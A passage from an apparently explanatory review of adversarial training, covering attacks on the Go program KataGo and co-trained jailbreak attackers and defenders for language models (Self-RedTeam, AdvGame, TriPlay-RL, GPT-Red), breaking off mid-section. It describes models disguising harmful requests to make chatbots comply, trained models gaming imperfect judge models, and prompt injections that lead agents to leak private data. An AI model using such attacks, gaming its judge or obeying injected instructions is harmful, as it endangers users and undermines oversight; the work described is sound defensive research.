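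Playing each defence against the other's attacker gives a better comparison. Adversary 9 had never played the December 2023 network, yet it won 66% of games against it at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. The continuous adversary, which was trained against the December network, won only 5% of games against victim 9. Training against a series of adversaries may therefore have given victim 9 broader protection against rings than the curated positions gave KataGo.

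Differences between the two adversaries could also explain this result. The continuous adversary was trained for 4,476 GPU-days, compared with 7,337 for adversary 9, and it relied on one narrow shape. Such a specialised strategy might fail against any other network, however well or badly defended.

The two projects differed in almost every relevant respect. Victim 9 has the older network design. Adversarial games made up 18% of its training, compared with a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's, but its defence training covered only about 64 million new positions, while KataGo's network trained on about 870 million between the start of the seeding and December 2023. KataGo also became stronger at ordinary Go over that period, while victim 9 became weaker. With as large a share of adversarial games as victim 9, KataGo's network might have done much better against rings, or it might have lost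 the strength that Wu wanted to protect.

*Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute where several of the team worked, makes the more modest claim that both methods made new attacks harder to find.

### Making attacks cheaper to find

Defending against each known attack took little compute, which is encouraging. Tseng and colleagues infer that a Go program might become fully robust if it trained on a large enough collection of attacks. But that collection would grow slowly, because finding an attack took far more compute than defending against it. If finding one had taken as little, the compute used for the nine rounds would have been enough for about 86 rounds.

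The researchers suggest two ways to reduce the compute needed, but tried neither. In relaxed adversarial training, the attacker only has to describe a kind of situation in which the system would fail, rather than produce an example. In Go, the attacker could then skip the long training needed to learn how to steer a superhuman opponent into forming a ring of stones. In latent adversarial training, the attacker alters the activations inside the victim's network instead of playing moves. It doesn't need complete games, because it can calculate damaging changes directly from the network's weights, which a developer has even if an outside attacker does not.

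Like MADRID's generated football situations, both shortcuts may use some of the training to defend against attacks that cannot happen. A harmful change to the activations may correspond to no possible Go position, and a description may cover situations that never arise. Either method would still be worthwhile if generating the attacks took little enough compute, or if the network learned a more general way of judging rings from the changes to its activations.

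Tseng and colleagues also suggest replacing ordinary self-play with methods that might discover and remove such weaknesses during the main training run. Candidates include PSRO and DeepNash, a system that learned the board game Stratego by a form of self-play designed to approach a Nash equilibrium. With PSRO, though, finding attacks would still take a lot of compute unless training each new opponent took much less than it did in this experiment.

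## How the attacker's own starting point shapes the attacks it finds

An adversary's games usually begin from an empty board, but its training also starts from a set of network weights and a first opponent weak enough to beat. The choice of weights and the choice of opponent both seem to have affected which attacks the Go adversaries found. Tseng and colleagues started some adversaries from an early version of the original attacker, before it had settled on capturing rings, and others from finished ring attackers. These runs are the best evidence in Go on how wide a range of attacks a live adversary discovers, although the team reports only one run of each set-up.

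### A ladder of opponents

Wang and colleagues gave their original adversary random weights, partly because an outside attacker would not have the victim's weights to copy. They also expected a random start to push the adversary towards the victim's weaknesses instead of towards playing better Go. At first, this adversary loses nearly every game to a strong program, but it still learns something from its defeats because KataGo's training method also trains the network to predict details such as who will own each point of the board.

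The adversary trained against a curriculum of 28 gradually stronger opponents. The first 11 were successively later KataGo networks playing without search, ending with the mid-2022 network. The other 17 were the mid-2022 network with increasing amounts of search, from 2 visits to 131,072. The adversary moved to the next opponent once it was winning more than half its games, or three-quarters in the later stages.

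Most of Tseng and colleagues' adversaries had a shorter curriculum. They played the target network from the start, when it used between 1 and 16 visits, and the team doubled its visits each time the adversary was winning often enough. Learning stalled when the steps were too large. When the gift adversary's opponent went from 4 visits to 8, the adversary's win rate fell sharply and it made very little progress, so the team added steps in between. After about 700 GPU-days, the curriculum moved it from 128 visits to 256 too soon, and the team had to move it back.

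A curriculum of this kind also filters attacks. An attack has to work against a victim that barely looks ahead before the adversary can refine it against one that searches deeply, and some attacks stop working as the victim's search deepens. Whether an attack keeps working depends largely on how many moves before the capture the victim makes its fatal mistake. Attacks that beat a victim searching with 4,096 visits seem to need a gap of at least three moves.

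Wang and colleagues took two sets of 25 games that their adversary won and counted the moves between the victim's last chance to save the game and the capture. In the first set, a partly trained adversary, which had faced at most 256 visits in training, beat a victim with 1,600 visits. The gap averaged 6.4 moves and was only three moves in six of the games. KataGo still chose a losing move in all six of those positions with 5,000 visits, and in four of them with 100,000. In the second set, the finished adversary beat a victim with ten million visits. The gap averaged 8.4 moves, and none was shorter than five. Very deep search defeats three-move traps, and that alone would raise the average among the adversary's wins. But the finished adversary was winning about three-quarters of its games at that setting, so the researchers think it had mainly learned to set deeper traps.

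### Early and late starts

The early version that Tseng and colleagues used was a checkpoint from the original adversary's training run, the first that could beat the mid-2022 KataGo network without search. It had taken only 164 GPU-days to train. At about that stage, the adversary lured the victim into building a large group with few liberties and scattered single stones around it "in atari", meaning that the victim could capture them on its next move. The victim would then fill one of its own last liberties to connect two groups, and lose everything on the next move. The large group was sometimes a ring, but more often not. The attack almost never worked when the victim searched with 4,096 visits.

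The table compares the two adversaries that began from this version with six that began from ring attackers. "Victim 9" is the network produced by the nine rounds of iterated adversarial training. The GPU-days exclude the compute used to train the starting network.

| Adversary | Started from | Opponents in training | GPU-days | Attack | Win rate by victim visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | Early version | December 2023 KataGo, 4 to 512 visits | 1,697 | Gift of two stones | 91% at 512, with a sharp fall above 1,024 |
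| Atari | Early version | Victim 9, 1 to 512 visits | 1,237 | Unusual ring | 81% at 512, 4% at 4,096 |
| Stall | Original cyclic | Victim 9, 8 to 512 visits | 211 | Ring | 91% at 512, 5% at 4,096 |
| Retrained cyclic | Original cyclic | Two seeded KataGo networks, 32 to 2,048 visits | 1,155 | Ring | 47% at 4,096, 17.5% at 100,000 |
| Continuous | Retrained cyclic | KataGo from August to December 2023, 1 to 1,024 visits | 1,098 | Ring | 65% at 4,096, 27% at 65,536 |
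| Big | Retrained cyclic | May 2024 KataGo, 16 to 1,024 visits | 293 | Large ring | 75% at 4,096, 56% at 65,536 |
| Adversary 9 | Adversary 8 | Victim 9, 4 to 512 visits | 1,005 | Ring around a diamond | 59% at 4,096, 42% at 65,536 |
| Transformer's adversary | Original cyclic | Transformer program, 1 to 2,048 visits | 409 | Ring | 78% at 65,536 |

Neither attack that started from the early version kept working against deep search, but five of the six that started from ring attackers did, at least in part. The sixth, the stall adversary, which passes on its first few moves, did not. Adversaries 5, 6 and 8 from the nine rounds also started from ring attackers, and they struggled against victims with as few as 16 visits. Starting from a later attacker therefore makes a durable attack more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

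The adversaries search 600 positions per move, so the three that beat victims with 512 visits might have won only because they searched more. Tseng and colleagues checked this by reducing the adversaries' search. The adversaries still won 13% to 29% of their games with no search, and 55% to 91% with 64 visits. They were exploiting real mistakes, though a victim with several thousand visits usually avoids them.

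The final attacks kept features of the networks they started from. The atari adversary ended up capturing rings, but it still surrounded them with stones in atari and finished by making the victim fill its own liberties. It had trained for 564 million steps beyond the early version, while the original adversary had needed only about 318 million steps from the same version to reach its final form. The stall adversary's rings, by contrast, look much like those of the original cyclic adversary it started from.

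Total compute could explain the results as well as the starting network does. If each adversary's total includes everything its ancestors used, the three that failed at high visits have the three lowest totals: 1,401 GPU-days for atari, 1,865 for gift and 2,434 for stall. The other five range from 2,632 to 7,337. But an adversary that starts from a late checkpoint inherits most of its total from its ancestors, so these runs cannot separate the two explanations. The amount of additional training poorly predicts whether an attack will keep working at high visits. The big adversary found a strong attack in only 293 GPU-days, while the gift adversary used almost six times as many without finding one that kept working.

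Tseng and colleagues also suggest that the order of opponents matters. The continuous adversary and adversary 9 both had intermediate victims in their training history, which may have steered them away from fragile tricks. The big and stall adversaries do not fit this explanation. Both began from ring attackers and then faced only the finished target, yet only one of the two attacks held up against deep search.

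### Jumps and plateaus

The amount of training an attack will need is very hard to predict. After the researchers blocked the passing trick, the original adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days. They considered cancelling the run but continued, partly because they had idle processors. The adversary's win rate then rose abruptly as it found a strategy that also worked against deep search. If the researchers had stopped a few days earlier, they might have concluded that a one-line rule about passing had made KataGo robust.

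By 500 GPU-days, the atari adversary was winning more than 60% of its games against victim 9 at 256 visits, sooner than the original adversary had learned to exploit the undefended network. Its progress then slowed, and by 1,401 GPU-days it was winning only 4% of games at 4,096 visits and none at 8,192. The original adversary had reached 94% against the undefended network at 4,096 visits after 1,206 GPU-days. The comparison is fairly close because both runs had passed through the same early version. Nine rounds of defence apparently did not delay an attack on a victim with little search, but they made an attack on a victim with a lot of search much harder to find.

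Tseng and colleagues point out that the atari adversary's training curve is equally consistent with a permanent plateau and a sudden later jump. Adversary 7 had a small jump of this kind. The team had planned to stop training it at 200 million steps, but its win rate began to rise noticeably faster at 190 million, so they continued to 372 million.

This makes it hard for a developer to decide when a system has passed an adversarial test. The stall and atari adversaries both levelled off against victim 9. With only those tests, victim 9 would have looked safe at high visits, but adversary 9 showed that it was not.

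### Starting from a competent player

When Tseng and colleagues started an adversary from the weights of its victim, the mid-2022 KataGo network, its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, even though it began with the victim's understanding of Go. Their other adversaries had shown clear progress by that point. The researchers concede that the win rate might have improved eventually, and 50 million steps is short compared with the 227 million used to train the early version.

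Wang and colleagues' reasoning about random weights would predict this failure. To set up a ring attack, a player has to give away most of the board, and a strong player's network rates the moves that do this as terrible. A weak adversary has much less to unlearn. Starting from the victim's weights is also close to ordinary self-play, in which the program faces an opponent that plays as it does, and years of self-play had not produced the ring attack either.

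An adversary that starts with some skill at Go can still find an exploit. Wang and colleagues also started one from an early KataGo network, much weaker than the victim. It learned to set up seki, a standoff in which whichever side moves first loses its stones. Normally both players leave a seki alone and pass, but the rule that the researchers had added to block the passing trick forced the victim to play and lose its stones. This was a new kind of attack, but it exploited the added rule rather than a weakness in the network, and the adversary lost to KataGo playing without that rule.

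### Whether an attack works on other networks

Running an adversary unchanged against a network it has never faced is one way to test whether two attacks exploit the same weakness. Wang and colleagues played the original cyclic adversary against two other strong Go programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, although its search still predicted KataGo's moves instead of theirs. It also won 2.5% of games against the transformer program at 512 visits. These rates are low, but a novice-level player would ordinarily win no games against such programs.

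Among the later adversaries, adversary 9 transferred best, winning 36% of games against the December 2023 KataGo network at 4,096 visits. The same attack worked against both networks, although one had learned about rings by playing attackers and the other from curated positions. The atari adversary won only 4% of games against the December network, even at 256 visits. The gift adversary won no games against the mid-2022 KataGo network, and none against the transformer even at four visits.

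An adversary's success against a new network is good evidence that the network shares the original victim's weakness, but failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. The adversary has to steer the whole game towards a position it can exploit, and a different opponent may respond differently at move 30. Older KataGo networks also misjudge the gift positions, so the gift adversary probably failed against them because it could not reach those positions. The continuous adversary also did badly against victim 9, even though that network was certainly vulnerable to rings.

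People can test this better because they can adapt an attack they understand to a new opponent. Kellin Pelrine used the original ring attack to beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and other players used it against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. Of the later attacks, Pelrine found the one on the transformer easiest to carry out, even when the transformer used 65,536 visits. He found the continuous adversary's attack hardest.

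The gift attack worked for him only against a victim without search. In several attempts at 256 and 512 visits, he set up the positions easily, but KataGo did not offer the stones. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the attack makes conflicting demands. The victim must rate that part of the board highly enough to play there, but must not search it deeply enough to see what happens a few moves later. The adversary can apparently meet both demands up to about 1,000 visits, but a person cannot. With a ring, the attacker mainly has to keep the danger hidden, and the capture can come almost any number of moves after the mistake.

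### Variety, or one weakness nine times

Whether the nine rounds of iterated training found different attacks depends on what counts as a different attack.

| Two attacks are of the same kind if | Kinds found in the nine rounds |
|---|---|
| their rings look alike | About six |
| a victim that learns to beat one can also beat the other | Up to nine |
| the same simple human defence stops both | One |

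The count is six if adversaries 4 to 6 are grouped together, because they all cut the inner group off from the edge of their own territory, and adversaries 7 and 8 are grouped together, because both build kos. The count is nine if each adversary is counted separately, because each victim beat every earlier adversary and then lost to the next one, although some of the middle adversaries succeeded only against victims with very little search. The count is one if the adversaries are grouped by the human defence, which is always to capture the inner group first.

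The researchers' own descriptions vary in the same way. Tseng and colleagues conclude that most of the reliably effective attacks belong to a single cyclic class, and they list the atari attack as a complex member of it. Their project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, presents the gift and atari attacks as two new strategies. A person needs a different defence against the atari attack, which is to capture one of the loose stones instead of filling a last liberty. Both attacks are therefore new kinds if they are classified by the defence a person needs, but only the gift attack is new if they are classified by the shape of the captured group.

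One reader's comment on *Beyond the Board* suggests that the attacks may all be versions of one problem with foresight, because they mostly work by pushing the disaster too far ahead for the network to detect. That fits the gift attack, which more search defeats, but it fits rings less well. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions where it had made its losing mistake with a million, and it still chose a losing move every time. Breaking a ring with a single stone also corrected the transformer's evaluation, which suggests that the shape itself causes the error.

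Counting the variants as up to nine attacks is more useful for estimating how much training a defence needs, because the victims had to learn each variant separately. But the argument for using a live attacker is that it can find weaknesses nobody has thought of, and all nine rounds found versions of the same weakness. Anyone who had seen the original attack could have guessed that rings of other sizes, in other places, might also work.

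This is probably because each adversary started from one that already captured rings. The latest victim had only learned to handle the latest rings, so a small change was usually the quickest way to start winning again. A comment on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, about the first attempts to fix KataGo, compares this kind of training to squeezing a balloon, since the weakness only moves elsewhere. In contrast, a rule completely blocked the passing trick, so the next adversary had to find a different attack and learned to capture rings.

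The training objective also does not encourage variety, because a win with a familiar trick counts as much as a win with a new one. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* contrasts attackers trained this way with MADRID, the search that fills a grid with different football situations. MADRID is designed to keep failures of different types and does not require training an attacker.

Starting from an earlier network may be a simple way to get more varied attacks, but the evidence is weak because only two adversaries started from the early version, and one of them found a new kind of attack. One success in two attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. The two runs also had different targets. The gift adversary faced a network that had already trained on ring positions for a year, which may have made rings harder to find. The continuous adversary still found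 them in the same network, though. The atari adversary returned to rings from a mostly different attack, which suggests that they were the easiest serious weakness to reach in victim 9.

The two runs with early starts also took more compute, using 1,237 and 1,697 GPU-days, whereas the attack runs in the nine rounds averaged about 570. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer who wanted new kinds of attack could therefore do between a third and a half as many runs, and would have to expect some of the attacks found to fail against deeper search.

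## Research experiments on language models: seed prompts and co-trained attackers

Attackers trained against language models tend to settle on one kind of attack, much as the Go adversaries settled on rings. The experiments are far smaller than those in Go, and some take only a few hours on four processors, so researchers have been able to train the same attacker against both a frozen defender and a learning one and compare the attacks it finds.

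The defender here is a chatbot trained to refuse harmful requests. The attacker is another language model that rewords such requests to get the defender to comply.

### What counts as a starting position

An episode usually has two moves. The attacker receives a seed prompt, a plain request from a list, and writes a disguised version of it. The defender sees only the disguised version and replies. A judge, usually a third language model, then decides whether the reply is harmful. The seed prompt is the starting position, and the attacker is the live opponent. Some developers also give the attacker human-written descriptions of attack techniques, which is more like starting a Go game with the attack already under way. Training the defender on a fixed list of prompts, without an attacker, is the nearest equivalent of training only from curated positions.

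Seed prompts differ from Go starting positions in several ways. A Go game that starts with a ring on the board contains a ring whatever the players do next, but an attacker can ignore its seed prompt and write about something else. Researchers therefore reward the attacker for keeping the seed's meaning, and a model has to judge whether it has.

The winner is also uncertain, because a judge model makes mistakes, whereas the rules of Go settle every game. Training favours outputs that exploit those mistakes. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave attackers a score of zero when they answered the harmful request themselves instead of writing a prompt for the defender. Defenders received no reward for answering English requests largely in a non-Latin script, which would have been an easy way to evade the judge. The defender can also refuse every request,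 an option with no equivalent in Go.

### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained a single language model to both attack and defend, a method they call Self-RedTeam. The seed prompts are 26,000 plain requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection. Half are harmful, and half are benign requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a request for a program that reads public government files rather than one that deletes them.

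Half of the harmful seeds and half of the benign seeds go to the defender unchanged. The model, acting as attacker, rewrites the rest, reasoning privately before it writes. It makes harmful seeds less obviously harmful, and makes benign seeds look dangerous while keeping them harmless. The same model then receives each new prompt as defender, reasons privately again and replies.

A judge model labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender gains points for a harmless reply and loses them for a harmful one. It also gains points for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a benign one, and loses them for doing the opposite. The attacker gets the same scores with the signs reversed. It earns a separate reward if its new prompt stays harmful when the seed was harmful, or benign when the seed was benign. Both roles also earn a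 reward for following the required format. Training rescales the rewards separately for each role, then updates the shared weights. The team found this rescaling essential for a model that learns from opposite rewards.

Benign seeds prevent the defender from winning every episode by refusing every message. The defender loses when it refuses an innocent request that the attacker has made look suspicious.

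Liu and colleagues prove that if the two roles reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to every possible prompt is safe by the judge's standard. If one prompt produced an unsafe reply, the attacker could send that prompt every time. The defender would then do better by always refusing, so this would not be an equilibrium. As in Go, nothing guarantees that training reaches an equilibrium. The result also doesn't ensure that the defender is useful, because a defender that refuses everything satisfies it.

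### A learning defender compared with a frozen one

Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker against a fixed defender to see how co-training affects the attacker. They had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each attacker, written from the same seeds, into 35 known tactics. The attacker trained against the fixed defender used one tactic in 86% of its attacks, embedding the request in a detailed story or context. The co-trained attacker's most common tactic accounted for 30% of its attacks.

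An "effective number of tactics" summarises the whole distribution:

effective number = 2^H, where H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here *p* is the share of attacks that use each tactic. If an attacker used four tactics equally often, the effective number would be four. The effective number was 4.6 for the co-trained attacker and 1.9 for the other. On benign seeds alone, the gap was smaller, about 4.9 versus 3.3.

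A second measure compares prompts using embeddings, lists of numbers that are closer together for texts with similar meanings. By this measure, the co-trained attacker's prompts were 17.8% more varied than the other attacker's. Most of that difference probably comes from the other attacker's prompts becoming less varied, since in a test with a Llama model, the co-trained attacker's prompts were only about 4% more varied than those of the same model before training.

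Liu and colleagues credit co-training for the variety of the attacker's prompts, but co-training was not enough by itself. When they removed the private reasoning, the co-trained attacker produced the least varied prompts of all, even less varied than those of the attacker with a frozen opponent.

### A live attacker compared with a fixed list

The table compares the defender with a version trained on a fixed list of prompts. It gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded in four public tests, so lower is better. Training for both versions also included ordinary helpful answers, to preserve conversational quality.

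| | Before training | Fixed list | Co-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B: WildJailbreak | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B: WildGuardTest | 16.9 | 12.2 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B: HarmBench | 13.1 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B: DAN | 21.7 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: WildJailbreak | 67.5 | 25.9 | 21.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: WildGuardTest | 23.7 | 10.2 | 9.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: HarmBench | 25.9 | 13.7 | 14.4 |
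| Llama-3.1-8B: DAN | 54.0 | 23.0 | 23.9 |

Co-training helped most on WildJailbreak, the collection that also supplied the seeds. It made no difference on DAN, a set of prompts from the internet that tell a chatbot to play a character without rules. When the team left out practice in giving helpful answers, co-training had a larger advantage on the Qwen model, including on DAN, where 4.0% of attacks succeeded with co-training and 12.2% without it. But conversational quality then fell sharply under both methods.

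The fixed list was a weak baseline. It seems to have contained only plain requests, because Liu and colleagues kept WildJailbreak's disguised ones for testing. The experiment did not include a large set of attacks that people had picked because they work, which would be the real counterpart of KataGo's curated positions. The results therefore show that training against disguised requests helps, but not that a co-trained attacker beats a well-chosen collection.

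The gains carried over unevenly to attackers that adapt to their target. The Qwen model's failure rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8% against an attacker that refines a single message over several attempts, but only from 76% to 66% against one that spreads the request over several turns of conversation. Self-RedTeam trains on single messages, which would explain the difference if it mainly protects against the kind of attack it trains on. Separate judge models scored both tests, so it is unlikely that the defender had merely learned to satisfy the judge used in training.

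Attack took far less compute relative to defence in Self-RedTeam than in Go, where it took 18 times as much. Adding the attacker lengthened Self-RedTeam's training by 44% to 48%, in line with the 50% more prompts the defender practised on. An attacker that writes one message has far less to learn than one that must steer a superhuman opponent through a hundred moves.

### Separate players with different goals

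Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to sharing weights between attacker and defender. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks on request is therefore unsafe as a defender, and that the defender's tendency to refuse can spread to the attacker. Liu and colleagues saw the second problem with Llama models, where the attacker began refusing to write attacks in fewer than 10% of saved versions.

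AdvGame also avoids giving the attacker the exact opposite of the defender's reward. A defender that produces gibberish has neither refused properly nor helped, so an attacker with reversed rewards can win by causing gibberish. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender helps with a harmful seed or avoids the request in a benign one. The seeds are again WildJailbreak's plain harmful and benign requests.

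For each seed, the attacker writes two versions of it, and the defender gives two replies to each version. The judge picks the better reply to each version, then compares the two versions by the replies they drew. It compares texts instead of scoring them because language models are more reliable at choosing between two texts than at rating one. A version that strays from the seed's meaning always loses to one that doesn't. The attacker and defender then each learn to favour their winning texts over their losing ones.

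AdvGame lowered the success rate of HarmBench attacks on Qwen2.5-7B from 31.6% to 4.7%, compared with 16.8% for Self-RedTeam. The results for Llama were mixed. AdvGame did worse than Self-RedTeam on DAN, at 42.0% against 32.3%, and the defender's rate of answering benign requests from WildJailbreak fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. AdvGame could also use far more compute, up to 768 GPU-hours per run (16 GPUs for 48 hours), while Liu and colleagues report that Self-RedTeam took two to four hours on four GPUs of the same type.

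Paulus and colleagues then removed one ingredient at a time. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks on the Qwen defender.

| | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Full method | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Attacker never learns to succeed | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge rates one reply at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| No averaging of recent weights | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

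The attacker in the third row learned only to write in the correct format, yet the defender trained against it was nearly as safe on HarmBench as the full method's defender and kept most of the gains elsewhere. A reliable judge mattered more than an improving attacker. Generating both players' episodes from a running average of their recent weights, which steadied training, also mattered more. With the less reliable judge, rewards looked better during training, but the defender did worse on every test.

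The third row is also relevant to whether training the attacker makes its attacks more diverse. Paulus and colleagues suggest that it does, but they infer this from the defender's safety scores.

A stronger attacker seems to make a stronger defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-7B defender against attackers of two sizes. Training against the larger one reduced WildJailbreak's success rate to 21.2%, compared with 31.7% for the smaller one. They normally trained the attacker alone against GPT-4.1 first. Without this step, the average success rate rose from 21.8% to 32.1% over three runs, with wide variation between runs, because the defender easily deflected the inexperienced attacker and so learned little from it. Similarly, the Go adversaries needed a curriculum of weaker opponents because an attacker learns little from an opponent it can't beat.

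### Seeds with techniques attached

*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses human expertise more directly. It combines each of 200 harmful requests from HarmBench with nine techniques for disguising a request, which people designed and illustrated with examples. This gives 1,800 seed prompts, far fewer than Self-RedTeam's 26,000 but with much more guidance.

TriPlay-RL trains three copies of a Qwen3 model in turn: an attacker, a defender and a judge. The judge learns to sort replies as unsafe, plain refusals, or safe and helpful, and the defender scores −1, 0 or +1 respectively. Because plain refusals score 0, the method needs no benign seeds to discourage blanket refusal. Several other models vote on the labels used to train the judge. The attacker gets points for beating several defenders, including fixed models from other families.

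After 16 rounds, the largest attacker's success rate against an untrained Qwen3-8B had risen from 22% to 68%. After ten rounds, the largest defender had cut the attack success rate on JailbreakBench, a public test, from 31.5% to 4.6%, with little change in its reasoning scores. The largest judge classified 98% of replies correctly at the end of training, but the smallest managed only 56%, so its attacker and defender were training on judgments that were wrong almost half the time.

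### Why success narrows the attacks

Two studies by Chris Tava give the most detailed account of how attackers lose variety. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), a Qwen2.5-14B attacker trained on 96 harmful requests against a smaller defender that was also learning. The attacker's instructions contained no attack techniques or examples, so it had to find its own.

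Tava measured variety by having the attacker write eight attacks on each of 26 other requests and averaging the distance between their embeddings:

variety kept = Σ d(trained attacker) / Σ d(untrained attacker)

In this ratio, *d* is the average distance between attacks on the same request, and the sums run over the requests. After 24 updates, three runs had kept 61% to 63% of the original variety, and the first attempt succeeded on 58% to 85% of requests, up from at most 4%. Variety fell partly because the attacks grew longer, and longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings. Among attacks of similar length, the loss was about 28% to 32% instead of 37% to 39%.

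The follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), compared a learning defender with a frozen one. The last column gives the share of attacks that beat the untrained defender after 24 updates.

| | Variety kept after 12 updates | After 24 updates | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen defender | 49.6% | 51.9% | 67.3% |
| Co-training | 89.1% | 55.2% | 83.7% |
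| Co-training, half the learning rate | 99.5% | 70.5% | 53.4% |

Halfway through, co-training seemed to have nearly solved the problem. By the end, the co-trained attacker was stronger than the one trained against a frozen opponent, but about as narrow. Lowering the learning rate mostly slowed training down. When Tava compared the runs at the same moderate level of success, the attacker with the lower learning rate was less varied than the normal co-trained one.

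Tava traces the narrowing to the reward, which is 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failure. The attacker writes 16 attacks on a request, and training compares each one with the rest:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one attack in 16 succeeds, its advantage is almost +4, while each failure gets about −0.25. Training then makes everything about that attack much more likely, including features unrelated to its success. If all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero, so training doesn't push an attacker that always wins with the same trick to try another.

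In all 72 updates of the first three runs, the successful attacks were also more similar to each other than the attacks as a whole were. An attack that resembled an earlier success was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than one that resembled a failure. This advantage was about as large just after the defender had learned as when it had not changed. In the last four updates at the normal learning rate, at least 80% of attacks opened with the same four words.

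This conflicts with Liu and colleagues' finding that co-training preserves variety. They ran each method three times, while Tava ran each set-up in the comparison once, though the three earlier co-trained runs also narrowed. A likely reason for the difference is how much the defender learned. Tava's defender trained for only about a dozen steps after every second attacker update, and more than half of the attacks still beat it at the end. Training puts little pressure on an attacker to change when its attacks keep succeeding. Self-RedTeam's defender learned at every step and gave harmless replies almost every time by the end.

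That cannot be the whole explanation, because Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker still settled on a few ways of framing requests even though their defender also learned to resist. Both they and Tava compare several attacks on the same request, as in the formula above, whereas Self-RedTeam generates one attack per seed and compares it with the whole batch. No one has yet compared these two procedures in otherwise identical runs.

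### Whether more varied seeds help

The evidence suggests that the attacker's range does not depend mainly on its starting positions, so a broader list of seeds is unlikely to be a simple remedy. Liu and colleagues gave 1,000 different seeds to the attacker trained against a frozen defender and mapped the attacks it wrote. The attacks were scattered early in training but later gathered in a few clusters. For example, the attacker kept writing about disinformation campaigns, whatever the seed had asked for. Only about 60% of its rewritten prompts matched their seeds in being harmful or benign.

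Human-written techniques did not prevent narrowing either. Tan and colleagues gave one attacker nine techniques to choose from and trained it from all 1,800 seeds, without a learning defender or any reward for variety. The attacker ended up repeating almost the same text.

Leaving out the techniques did not give a better result. Tava's untrained attackers succeeded with only a few attacks. Most of these asked for the content in another format, such as a translation or a list, and none framed the request as fiction or a hypothetical question. By the last three updates, fictional or hypothetical framing accounted for 63% of successes across the three runs. The attackers had found a framing that worked better than their initial attacks and then stopped exploring.

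Seeds seem to influence the subject of the attacks more than the method, and with a frozen defender even the subject can drift away from the seeds. But the studies differ in their models and training methods as well as their seeds, so they cannot show the effect of a tenfold increase in seeds alone.

How much variety remains also depends on the measure. In one of Tava's runs, 79% of the final successes used the same framing. In another, the most common framing accounted for 32%, and three others had substantial shares. Yet by the embedding measure, the two attackers had kept 64% and 62% of their variety. The second attacker had apparently kept several tactics but used each more uniformly. For a defender, the number of tactics probably matters more, for the same reason that in Go it mattered more whether the attack was a ring than how large the ring was.

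### Rewarding variety

TriPlay-RL penalises an attacker for repeating itself. The method keeps a pool of successful attacks and compares each new success with them in two ways, by shared sequences of words and by the similarity of their embeddings. Each similarity *s* adds a weighted penalty of

e^(ks) − 1, with k = ln(11/6)

The penalty is zero for an attack unlike any in the pool and rises to 5/6 at a similarity of 1. It rises faster as similarity grows, so an attacker can reuse part of a successful idea with only a small penalty.

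Tan and colleagues tested the penalty and the co-training separately. Their diversity score is 1 minus the average similarity between attacks.

| | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Defender and judge also learn | 0.588 | 0.514 |
| Only the attacker learns | 0.156 | 0.004 |

Co-training made far more difference than the penalty. This supports Liu and colleagues, but the scores were measured only at the fourth round of training. Tava's results also strongly favoured co-training until the second half of the run. The penalty may be more useful in longer training if co-training only delays the narrowing.

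The least varied attacker in the table had the highest success rate against a weakly defended model, at 98%, but it beat a better defended Llama model less than 3% of the time. With both co-training and the penalty, the rates were 85% and 6.6%. A developer who tested the attackers only on the weakly defended model would have chosen the one least effective against other models.

Remedies that work on individual words have helped less. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried a bonus for keeping the attacker's choice of each next word unpredictable, which increased variety slightly but was hard to tune. Another method kept the word choices unpredictable, but the attacker kept using the same dominant strategy. An attacker can phrase one idea in thousands of ways, so varied wording does not necessarily mean varied tactics.

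They suggest rewarding strategies that differ from earlier ones, giving the attacker several sets of instructions, and adding outside attacks in other styles to the defender's training. The last would combine a live attacker with curated prompts, and they expect it to help even if the attacker stays narrow. They tested none of the three. They also propose training against a varied pool of defenders. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that this makes attacks more diverse.

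## Co-trained attackers in the training of commercial language models

In the largest published case of co-training, OpenAI trained an attacker called GPT-Red alongside a group of defenders in 2026, then used the finished attacker to help train its production model GPT-5.6. Training the attacker took roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model, according to the paper *GPT-Red*, whereas Self-RedTeam took a few hours on four processors.

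GPT-Red specialises in prompt injections, which are instructions planted in text that a model reads. A direct injection arrives in the chat and conflicts with higher-ranking instructions from the developer. An indirect injection sits in an email, web page or file that the model opens while working as an agent, using software tools to carry out a task. An agent that obeys the injection might send a user's private data to a stranger. Because the agent is usually partway through its task when it reads the injection, an episode resembles a Go game that starts from a mid-game position.

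### One training episode

Each episode has seven steps:

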